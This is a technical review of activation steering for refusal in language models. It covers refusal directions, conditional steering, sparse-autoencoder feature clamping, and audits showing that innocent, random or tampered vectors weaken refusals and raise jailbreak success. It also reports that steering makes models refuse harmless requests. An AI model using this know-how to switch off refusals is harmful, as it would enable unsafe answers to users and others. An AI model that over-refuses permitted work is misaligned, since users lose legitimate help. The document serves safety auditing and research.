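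A service that returns these probabilities also gives up some control over the output, even if it doesn't accept logit bias, because a customer's software can use them to choose each token itself. Liu and colleagues did this to reduce toxic output from GPT-3 Ada, whose weights they did not have. OpenAI's API gave them only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, yet the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

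People could use the same access for the opposite purpose, and Liu and colleagues warned that methods like theirs could be used to generate hateful text. In a separate experiment on GPT-2, they steered the mood of the text, and reversing the sign of the steering strength cut the share of positive continuations from 94% to 4%.

Returning a shorter list of probabilities reveals less, but none of these studies establishes a safe length. Customers have good reasons to want probabilities, such as checking how confident a model is in an answer. For many, the probability of the token the service chose would be enough. An operator can return only that probability and reserve longer lists for customers who explain why they need them.

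The concern is greatest for open weights, because anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read the probability of every token. Developers often publish a base model and its safety-trained version together, and the two usually share a vocabulary, which makes them easy to compare. A hosted service can return fewer probabilities or close an account when it discovers misuse, but a developer can't recall weights after people download them. Keeping the base version private would remove one side of the comparison, but it wouldn't rule out contrastive methods, since ROSE and Self-CD get both predictions from a single model.

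## Steering a language model towards refusing harmful requests

Unlike most guidance methods, activation steering needs only one run of the network per token, so it adds almost no time. It can easily make a model refuse more often, but it is much harder to limit the extra refusals to harmful requests while keeping other answers accurate and readable.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions at different layers and token positions by subtracting the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean activation on 128 harmful ones. They tested each candidate on separate instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing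 little else.

They then tested the effects of removing and adding that vector. Without steering, the models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and almost none of 100 harmless instructions. Removing its direction from the models' activations made them refuse far fewer harmful requests and give unsafe answers. Adding the vector made them refuse harmless instructions too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous".

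Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". They also used a separate model to judge whether each answer was harmful, because a damaged model may produce nonsense that contains none of these phrases.

The experiment is strong evidence that one direction is enough to control refusal in these models. It doesn't rule out other directions that do the same, since the researchers kept only one vector per model.

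### Several directions with one effect

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a search for refusal cones, which are sets of directions that strengthen refusal, made by adding a few basic directions together in any non-negative amounts. For example, if (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a refusal cone, then (1, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) also strengthen refusal. The search kept the basic directions at right angles to each other to avoid counting near-copies. It found cones with up to five dimensions in every model tested, so an operator who monitors only one direction for tampering could miss a change along another.

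*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others concerned incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities, or requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A few pairs were close to 0.

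Removing a direction computed from safety refusals mostly stopped the models from refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

When Joad and colleagues added the directions instead, their effects were much more similar. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of each group. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless ones.

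| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Hate speech | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 100% / 97% | 88% / 85% | 96% / 100% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Across all 11 directions and three models, the share of correct decisions stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, compared with 50% without steering. The models refused more but were no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The steering strengths were close to the maximum useful setting, and the harmless prompts were unusually difficult. But refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests also rose together at lower strengths.

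The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. Directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while some safety directions produced moral judgements. Joad and colleagues looked for the reason with sparse autoencoders and found that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, while other features are specific to a topic or style.

One vector is therefore enough to raise a model's refusal rate, and replacing it with another refusal direction is unlikely to fix over-refusal. The operator has to control when the steering applies and how strongly.

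### Steering every request

The simplest set-up adds the refusal vector to every request. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They ran 15,314 harmful prompts on eight open models and, for each model, selected 50 prompts that had produced clearly usable harmful answers. They tested steering on four of these models.

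For each of the 50 prompts, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants, including rewordings, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts kept the original's structure and five reused its harmful words. For example, a question about making a pistol fire silently with common tools could become one about making a bicycle run quietly, or one about the history of silencers.

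Always-on steering raised Gemma 3 4B's refusal rate on the harmful prompts from 18.2% to 87.1%, but it also raised the refusal rate on the similar harmless prompts from 1.2% to 71.6%. Across the four models, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell by 6 to 22 percentage points.

The refusal rates come from an automatic classifier that agreed with the majority of three people on 92.6% of 202 responses. It missed refusals more often than it mislabelled other responses as refusals, so the true over-refusal rates may be slightly higher. Everyday users would see lower rates, because most of their requests resemble harmful ones less closely than the test prompts do.

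### Checking the request first

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) presents Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which adds the refusal vector only for certain kinds of request. CAST uses a second vector, the condition vector, to recognise those requests.

"Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering" built a condition vector for harmful requests by generating 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and pairing each with a harmless instruction. It recorded the model's average activations for every prompt and used the direction along which these averages varied most as the condition vector. Because half the prompts were harmful and half were harmless, this direction should mostly reflect the difference between the two groups.

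When a request arrives, the software does the following:

- It takes the activation at a chosen layer and finds the part that lies along the condition vector.
- It computes the cosine similarity between the whole activation and that part.
- It compares the similarity with a threshold.
- If the result meets the condition, it adds the refusal vector at chosen layers for the rest of the answer.

Suppose the condition vector is (0, 1) and a request produces the activation (3, 4). The part along the condition vector is (0, 4), and its similarity to the whole activation is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. An activation of (4, 3) would give 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7 and a rule to steer above it, only the first request triggers the refusal vector. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also compress large values before making the comparison.)

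An automatic search chooses the layer, the similarity threshold and whether to steer when the similarity is above or below that threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. This value applies only to that model. Raising it causes more requests to be steered, both harmful and harmless.

Reversing the comparison applies the refusal vector to the opposite set of requests, so the model would refuse harmless requests and would not be steered to refuse harmful ones. Operators should therefore protect the comparison rule as carefully as the sign of the steering vector.

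Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows refusal rates for three of their seven models.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless, before | Harmless, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

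For comparison, Llama 2 13B, which has its own safety training, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without steering.

The condition for refusing can also be narrower than "harmful". Lee and colleagues built vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, crime planning and health questions, and combined them in rules such as "refuse if the request is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion". An operator of a health assistant could reverse the rule so that the model refuses everything except health questions. Such restrictions worked better for topics that differ clearly from the rest. Rules that added refusals for some topics and removed them for others could interfere with each other.

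### Harder tests of selective steering

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on harmless prompts that were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro. CAST did much worse on Canesse and colleagues' harmless prompts, which share words or structure with harmful ones.

They also tested two later methods, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer. According to *ALTSTEER* (2026), AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength for each request using a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. AlphaSteer computes the change from the activation, using a rule designed to add almost nothing to the activations of harmless requests. For example, suppose harmless requests produce activations such as (3, 0) and (5, 0), where the second number is always 0. A rule that multiplies the refusal vector by the second number and adds the result to the activation leaves these unchanged,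 but it adds twice the refusal vector to (3, 2).

Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of similar harmless prompts refused.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% / 1.4% | 32.2% / 0.8% | 31.2% / 2.9% | 18.2% / 1.2% |
| Always-on steering | 95.6% / 33.2% | 89.9% / 36.8% | 88.4% / 52.2% | 87.1% / 71.6% |
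| CAST | 82.5% / 17.6% | 67.5% / 8.6% | 81.5% / 29.2% | 58.5% / 23.2% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% / 15.6% | 77.2% / 4.0% | 88.5% / 34.7% | 87.6% / 13.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5% / 5.8% | 73.2% / 4.2% | 87.7% / 26.2% | 65.8% / 5.2% |

Models refused fewer harmless prompts with each of the three selective methods than with always-on steering. None of the three was best on every model, and Llama 3.1 8B still refused more than a quarter of the similar harmless prompts with each one.

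General accuracy was a poor guide to over-refusal. CAST lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but the model refused 29.2% of the similar harmless prompts. With AlphaSteer, Mistral and Gemma refused only about 5% of those prompts, but their MMLU scores fell by more than 10 points. An operator who measured only one of these effects could choose a method that does badly on the other.

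The cause of the over-refusal also varied. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer mostly refused harmless prompts that shared the structure of a harmful one, while CAST on Gemma reacted more to shared words. Operators can build a similar test by writing harmless prompts that share the words or structure of harmful requests their own model has answered.

The method in *ALTSTEER* steers the model both towards refusal and towards a constructive alternative, coordinating the two as the model writes its answer.

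### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

Operators can also take the refusal direction from a sparse autoencoder. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training. They gave it one obviously harmful request, which it refused, and found 52 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then strengthened each feature in turn on 250 test prompts and chose the one that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

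They then clamped this feature, setting it to a fixed value on every token, whatever the input. The refusal rates below are for prompts from WildGuard, some of which disguise a harmful request as role-play or a hypothetical scenario. The last column shows accuracy on school maths problems.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
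| Safety instruction in the system prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Feature clamped to 12, flagged prompts only | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

At a value of 12, the model refused two thirds of safe prompts, and its MMLU score fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues never saw the model refuse a question from these tests, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lost accuracy. On MMLU, the model picked answer C far more often than any other. An operator can check for a similar bias by counting how often a steered model gives each answer.

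Steering with features unrelated to refusal can also damage the model's performance. Clamping a feature for philosophy could reduce accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature, and it made philosophers appear in unrelated answers. For example, a request for the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles' email address produced the false claim that Alan Turing had created them.

The choice of feature made a large difference. With another refusal feature clamped to 12, Phi-3 Mini refused 79.1% of unsafe prompts and 19.5% of safe ones, and its maths accuracy was 76.9%. Clamping both features to 12 raised the refusal rate for safe prompts to 90.3% and reduced maths accuracy to 8.3%.

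Small increases in steering strength can also cause sudden damage. On Llama 3.1 8B, raising the value of one refusal feature from 2 to 3 increased refusals of unsafe prompts only from 76.5% to 82.2%, but cut maths accuracy from 76.6% to about 7%. MMLU accuracy fell less, from 63.4% to 53.1%. Written reasoning broke down well before multiple-choice answering did, so operators should test both.

### Attacks on the steered model

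Lower values were enough against some attacks. Clamping both refusal features to 4 reduced the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds a computer-generated string to a request, from 53.8% to 13.0%. The MMLU score fell by 3 points, and maths accuracy rose slightly. But O'Brien and colleagues generated the strings against the unsteered model. An attacker who could generate them against the steered model might succeed more often.

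PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, was harder to stop. Clamping the main feature to 6 lowered its success rate only from 91.4% to 82.0%. A value of 12 lowered it to 10.0%, but by then the model had lost much of its general ability.

The results for Crescendo, an attack that approaches a harmful request gradually over as many as ten turns, are less reliable. Its average success rate was 55.9% without protection, 32.6% with the main feature clamped to 12, and 29.4% with the safety instruction. A second set of results, apparently for the same safety instruction, gives a rate of 71.2%. O'Brien and colleagues say the discrepancy points to difficulties with using a language model as the judge.

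The last row of the table comes from a small test of conditional steering, in which the software clamped the feature only if a separate classifier flagged the prompt as unsafe. This avoided most of the damage but let through unsafe prompts that the classifier missed. The result may be too favourable, because WildGuard's developers built both the classifier and the test collection.

An operator with such a classifier could block every prompt it flags. Steering is more useful for borderline prompts, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, because the model can still answer if the classifier is wrong.

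### Steering throughout an answer

A model that starts an answer well can still go wrong later. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered a model throughout long answers and over several turns of conversation. They tested honesty and compassion and left refusal to future work, so they report no refusal rates.

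They gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to hide its own mistakes or to be dismissive towards distressed users. They then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. They got both the steering direction and a threshold between good and bad behaviour from a simple classifier, trained on 50 scenarios for honesty and 50 user prompts for compassion.

They compared three rules for changing a token's position along that direction:

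- Fixed steering adds the same amount to every token.
- Target steering changes only tokens below the threshold and moves them all to the same target.
- Mirror steering also changes only tokens below the threshold, but moves each one in proportion to its distance from the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 2 and the target is 5. Target steering moves tokens at 1 and 1.9 to 5, while mirror steering at a strength of 1 moves them to 3 and 2.1. Both methods leave a token at 3 unchanged, whereas fixed steering changes all three tokens.

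Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion and, separately, for coherence on the same scale. Without steering, Llama's MMLU accuracy was 82.2%.

| Set-up | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious system prompt | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| With fixed steering | 75 | 89 | about 69% | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
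| With target steering | 77 | 87 | 65.8% | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| With mirror steering | 62 | 89 | 78.9% | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

Mirror steering restored less of the desired behaviour but did the least damage. Target steering restored honesty the most, but it lowered coherence by 8 points and MMLU accuracy by 16 points. The coherence score reflects little of the drop in accuracy because it measures the quality of the writing, which can be good even when the answer is wrong.

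Target steering lost so much accuracy because many tokens in ordinary questions fell below the honesty threshold, and the rule moved them all the way to the target. Operators can check for this before deployment by running ordinary requests through the model and counting how many tokens the rule would change.

Steering had to cover the prompt as well as the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens the model generated, honesty reached just 38 to 42, depending on the rule. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts to write.

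Fixed steering for compassion also caused problems in long conversations. Over ten turns, coherence declined and the share of repeated four-token sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%, an increase that a single-turn test would miss. Mirror steering kept this share stable. At higher strengths, fixed steering also lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

The best settings differed between models. On Qwen3.6-27B, fixed steering restored the most honesty, scoring 80 compared with 66 for target steering and 54 for mirror steering. All three had coherence scores of 92 or 93. The best layer was halfway through Qwen's network but about a third of the way through Llama's, so an operator has to search again for each model.

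### Persona vectors and activation limits

Anthropic's work on persona vectors (2025) applies steering to character traits such as sycophancy. Its later work on an assistant direction (2026) limits how far activations can move away from the model's usual role as an assistant. This limit resembles target steering but moves an activation only as far as the boundary. With a boundary of 2, a token at 1 moves to 2 and a token at 3 stays where it is. This is a smaller change than steering the token to a target of 5, but it works only if the operator sets the boundary so that ordinary answers rarely cross it.

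### Use in public products

Steering is unlikely to slow a model enough to prevent wider use. Herbster and colleagues measured 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and 60.6 to 61.3 with it, a difference within measurement error. They tested one request at a time, so results might differ on a service that handles many requests at once.

Neither Herbster and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues report that a company steers a public model in production. O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, concluded that developers need to understand and address the loss of general ability before they can deploy feature steering in practice.

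Steering a model for honesty, compassion or another trait can weaken its refusals, even if the vector has no obvious connection with safety. Operators therefore have to check refusals too, and may need to remove a harmful component from the vector to repair it.

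## Checking whether a steering vector weakens refusals

A developer can add a steering vector to make a model answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. The vector may work but also make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse. Tests of the JSON won't reveal this, so operators have to check refusals separately, whatever the vector is for.

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this case. They made a JSON vector from 400 harmless requests by comparing the activations with and without an instruction to use JSON. They also made a compliance vector, meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. They made it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer. They then gave three steered models the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, another test collection, without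 disguising them.

Both vectors raised the attack success rate on all three models. The compliance vector raised Llama 3 8B's rate from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 0% to 11.5% and its share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. The compliance vector could bring Llama 3 8B little benefit, since the unsteered model refused only 2% of harmless test requests. According to the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Steering Externalities*, vectors for truthfulness and reasoning also weaken safety.

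### A vector's name is a poor guide

Li and colleagues tested steering vectors for nine behaviours on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They sent each request unchanged and with two simple attacks, one that dictates how the answer must begin and one that forbids the usual wording of a refusal. Depending on the vector, model and attack, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

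With plain requests, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 points, but a vector for "self-awareness" raised Qwen2.5 14B's rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80%. The same vector lowered the model's MMLU score only from 78.2% to 77.2%, so a test of general knowledge would not have revealed the problem.

Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models easier to attack, as one might expect of traits that make a model more agreeable. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to attack, even though it sounds riskier. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made them harder to attack, but it made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. Subtracting a vector had roughly the opposite effect to adding it, so an operator who uses or offers both options has to test both.

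In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random steering vectors, adding each one at a middle layer while the model answered the 100 JailbreakBench requests. Without steering, the models refused every request. With a random vector, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer 4.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5 7B did so 3.8% of the time. At the strength they used, Llama's MMLU score fell by less than 1%.

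They also tested 1,000 sparse autoencoder features on Llama 3.1 8B, and the average was again 4.6%. Of these, 817 broke at least one refusal, and the worst broke 35. The worst feature's label describes verbs that express possibility, such as "might" and "could". Others among the most harmful were labeled "providing a list of options" and "brand identity". Someone reviewing the labels would have no reason to reject any of these features.

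The equal averages don't show that features and random vectors are equally risky, because the researchers added the features at a later layer, where random steering did less damage. In a smaller test on one request, with the same layer and strength for both, steering with features broke the refusal 1 to 4 percentage points more often than steering with random vectors.

Korznikov and colleagues then tried the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public interface, at its default settings. They published five harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered under this steering. Because they chose the examples, the test shows that a harmless-looking feature can break refusals in a public service, but not how often it does. Some answers included an opening note that the model would not really help, but then provided the help anyway. Others presented the harmful content as fiction.

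The same researchers found that combining several random vectors can produce one that weakens refusals much more broadly. A vector from an outside source may also have been tampered with. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes how someone could alter a shared vector for bullet-point formatting so that it also suppresses refusals.

### Vectors taken from a retrained model

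Developers can also make a vector by retraining a copy of a model and measuring how its activations changed. Such a vector can transfer more of the retraining's effects than they intended. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect.

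Researchers trained a copy of Qwen3.5 27B on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. They ran the original and the copy on the same prompts and averaged the differences between their activations. They then added this average to the original model's activations in four middle layers, but only while the model read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a coherent, harmful answer. The requests came from StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300), which cover many subjects besides programming.

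| Version of Qwen3.5 27B | StrongREJECT | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Copy trained on insecure code | 19.8% | 28.7% |
| Original with the insecure-code vector | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| Copy trained on secure code | 9.9% | 15.0% |
| Original with the secure-code vector | 0% | 0% |

Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also produced harmful answers. Unlike the JSON vector, these came from harmful training data, but an operator could make one by accident, for example by training on a large collection of code that nobody had checked for security flaws.

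The secure-code vector is an important control because it was applied at the same layers with the same multiplier, and almost all the answers were coherent. Steering at that setting therefore doesn't have to break refusals. But an auditor who tested only the vector would miss that training on secure code had weakened the copy's refusals, so an operator who releases the retrained copy has to test the copy itself.

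The exact rates are less certain than the contrast, because what appears to be the same insecure-code set-up scored 33.6% on StrongREJECT, rather than 23.3%, in a separate comparison of layers.

These are also the most recent models on which any study described here measured refusals. Qwen3.5 dates from 2026, and steering increased harmful answers on all three sizes tested, from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Herbster and colleagues steered the newer Qwen3.6 27B towards honesty but did not measure refusals. The tests of innocent vectors and random directions used models from 2025 or earlier, so an operator who adds a formatting vector to a 2026 model has no published failure rate to rely on.

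### Setting up the comparison

The audit runs the same requests with and without the vector and compares the answers. Everything else should match the product, including the system prompt, the layer, the tokens that the software steers and the way it picks each token. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. The requests should include:

- ordinary requests of the kind the vector is for, to confirm that it works
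- plain harmful requests from many categories
- the same harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts
- harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, to check for over-refusal

Testing a steering vector only at its highest strength can miss the strength that produces the most harmful answers. Korznikov and colleagues tried random vectors on a single harmful request at eight strengths, measured relative to the average length of the model's activations. On Falcon3 7B, the rate of harmful answers peaked at 3% at a strength of 0.75, then fell because the model started to write nonsense. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate reached 18% at 2.0, the highest strength tested. If users can adjust the strength, the operator should test several values across the whole range.

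Steering can also change behaviours other than refusal. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models against bias, hallucination or refusal and measured the side effects on other kinds of safety. One vector, meant to stop Llama 3.1 8B from contradicting a text it had been given, left the model partly jailbroken, more openly biased and worse at moral judgements, even when they applied it only to selected prompts. Across the study, sycophancy and other social behaviours changed the most, while scores on reasoning tests moved by less than 2 points on average. An operator who tests only reasoning would miss most of these side effects.

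Siu and colleagues used a first check that takes little compute and that operators can copy. They ran harmless prompts with and without steering and discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the next-token probabilities too much. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled when they steered refusal or hallucination. Because the filter uses only harmless prompts, operators still need to run the refusal tests on any vector that passes.

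### Why plain requests are not enough

A steered model can keep refusing plain harmful requests and still become much easier to jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, found this with vectors meant to reduce over-refusal. They distinguish three kinds of specificity, meaning the extent to which steering changes only what it should:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
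- Control specificity means that it keeps a closely related behaviour, in this case refusing plain harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps that related behaviour under changed conditions, in this case when the harmful request is inside a jailbreak prompt.

They tested five steering methods on four models. To protect refusals, they included examples of correctly refused harmful requests when they built the vectors. The table shows the results for the common method of subtracting average activations. The first results column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered. The other two give safety scores for its responses to harmful requests, where 100% means the automatic judge found no harm.

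| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety, plain requests | Safety, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, safety fell by 4 points on plain requests and 28 points under jailbreak prompts, so a test with only plain requests would have missed most of the loss. Safety under jailbreak prompts fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. General abilities mostly remained intact, though one method lowered Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score by 29 points.

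Goyal and Daumé's good results on plain requests may partly reflect how they chose the steering strength. They picked the value that best separated harmless requests from plain harmful ones, which in effect tuned the vector to pass that test. Operators who tune a vector this way should expect the same gap between results on plain requests and on jailbreak prompts, and should keep the jailbreak prompts for the final test.

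Goyal and Daumé also found that a jailbreak prompt moves a harmful request's activations closer to the region where harmless requests lie. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region also makes it more willing to answer the disguised request.

Xiong and colleagues also found that steering raised the success rate of attacks that rewrite a request in response to the model's answers. The attacker in their tests could only send prompts and read replies. One such attack succeeded on Llama 2 7B 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector.

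An average over several attacks can hide the result of the worst one. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in seven attack scenarios.

| Model | Average attack success, without → with steering | Worst case, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% → 35.0% | 43.5% → 63.5% |
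| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% → 26.8% | 20.6% → 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% → 12.5% | 4.7% → 51.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks the safest on average, but in the worst case about half the attacks on the steered model succeeded. Li and Kasneci chose these three behaviours because steering affects them strongly, so a typical vector may weaken refusals less.

### How many requests to test

A test with few requests can easily miss a real problem. Suppose a vector gives each harmful request a 4.6% chance of getting a harmful answer, the average that Korznikov and colleagues measured on Llama 3.1 8B. A test of 20 independent requests then has a 39% chance (0.954^20) of producing no harmful answers. With 100 requests, that chance falls to about 1%.

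| True failure rate | No failure in 20 requests | No failure in 100 | No failure in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 39% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

The table can also be used to estimate how high the failure rate could be when a test finds no failures. If 100 requests produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. An operator who wants to rule out a rate of 1% needs about 300 requests without a failure. A service that receives a million harmful requests a year would still give 10,000 harmful answers at a rate of 1%.

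The choice of requests matters as much as the number. When steered with random vectors, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 13% of requests about fraud and deception, but only 0.1% of those about sexual content. At these rates, an auditor who tested 20 requests in each category would have a 6% chance of seeing no compliance for fraud and a 98% chance for sexual content. Korznikov and colleagues also found that a feature's success in one category was a poor predictor of its success in another. A test therefore has to cover every category that matters to the operator.

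Some features are also much safer than others. If every feature had a 4.6% chance of breaking the refusal on each request, only about 9 of the 1,000 features would have broken no refusals, but 183 broke none. An operator therefore can't assume that a published average applies to their own vector.

Answers to the same request are likely to be similar, so sending one request five times gives less evidence than sending five different requests. Repeats are still useful if the product picks tokens at random, since a user can try again after a refusal. Korznikov and colleagues always took the most likely token, so their figures are for a single attempt.

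When the unsteered model also fails sometimes, the operator has to compare two rates, which takes more requests. For example, Xiong and colleagues tested the rewriting attack PAIR on only 50 requests. Its success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 10% to 14% with the JSON vector, or from five requests to seven. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Their result for plain requests is much stronger evidence, because they tested 400 requests and the rate rose from 0% to 11.5%.

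### When the judge is wrong

An audit usually needs an automatic judge, because few operators can read thousands of answers. Korznikov and colleagues used the language model Qwen3 8B as the judge and had people check 100 answers it had marked as harmful. Six were safe. Correcting for this lowers the average rate of harmful answers from 4.6% to about 4.3%.

But the check did not measure how many harmful answers the judge missed. If the judge caught only 80% of them, the true rate would be 4.3% ÷ 0.8, or about 5.4%. The check also drew one answer from each of the 100 requests, although most of the harmful answers came from a few categories, so the judge's accuracy on a typical flagged answer may differ from 94%.

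The same figures imply that the judge wrongly flags about 0.3% of safe answers. These errors matter more when a vector is safe. In a test with 100 requests, a safe vector would have about a 25% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so an operator who rejected every vector with even one flagged answer would discard many safe ones. It is better to have a person read all the flagged answers, along with a random sample of the rest to look for misses.

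A judge that searches for refusal phrases would count some of the "brand identity" answers as refusals, because they began with a disclaimer. Steering can also change the form of an answer, so a judge that works well on ordinary prose may do worse on JSON. The operator should check the judge on answers from the steered model.

An evaluation needs a rule for counting nonsensical answers. Suppose 100 harmful requests produce 5 harmful answers, 45 refusals and 50 nonsensical answers. Korznikov and colleagues count nonsense as safe, which gives a harmful-answer rate of 5%, while Li and colleagues leave it out of the total, which gives 10%. In their own tests the choice made almost no difference, because the models rarely wrote nonsense.

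Cao and colleagues found that varying the steering strength made a large difference. This test used earlier layers of Qwen3.5 27B than their main test.

| Strength | Coherent harmful answers, out of 313 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.3%) |
| 2 | 27 (8.6%) |
| 2.5 | 117 (37.4%) |
| 3 | 40 (12.8%) |
| 5 | 0 (0%) |

Harmful answers became less common above a strength of 2.5 because more answers were incoherent, not because the model's refusals had recovered. At a strength of 3, only 63 answers were coherent, and 40 of those (63%) were harmful. At 5, only four were coherent. An audit report should therefore give the numbers of harmful, safe and incoherent answers separately.

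### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the damage?

Researchers disagree about whether an operator can audit a steering vector by computing its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. If vectors weakened refusals only by pointing away from that direction, this calculation could replace most of the test requests.

Li and colleagues found a close link. For each vector, they measured the cosine similarity with the refusal direction. They then measured how fast the attack success rate changed with the steering strength:

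slope = (rate at +1.5 − rate at −1.5) ÷ 3

Vectors tended to raise the attack success rate when they pointed away from the refusal direction and to lower it when they pointed along it. The table shows how much of the variation in the slopes is explained by the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction.

| Model | Plain requests | Attack that dictates the opening | Attack that forbids refusal wording |
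|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% |
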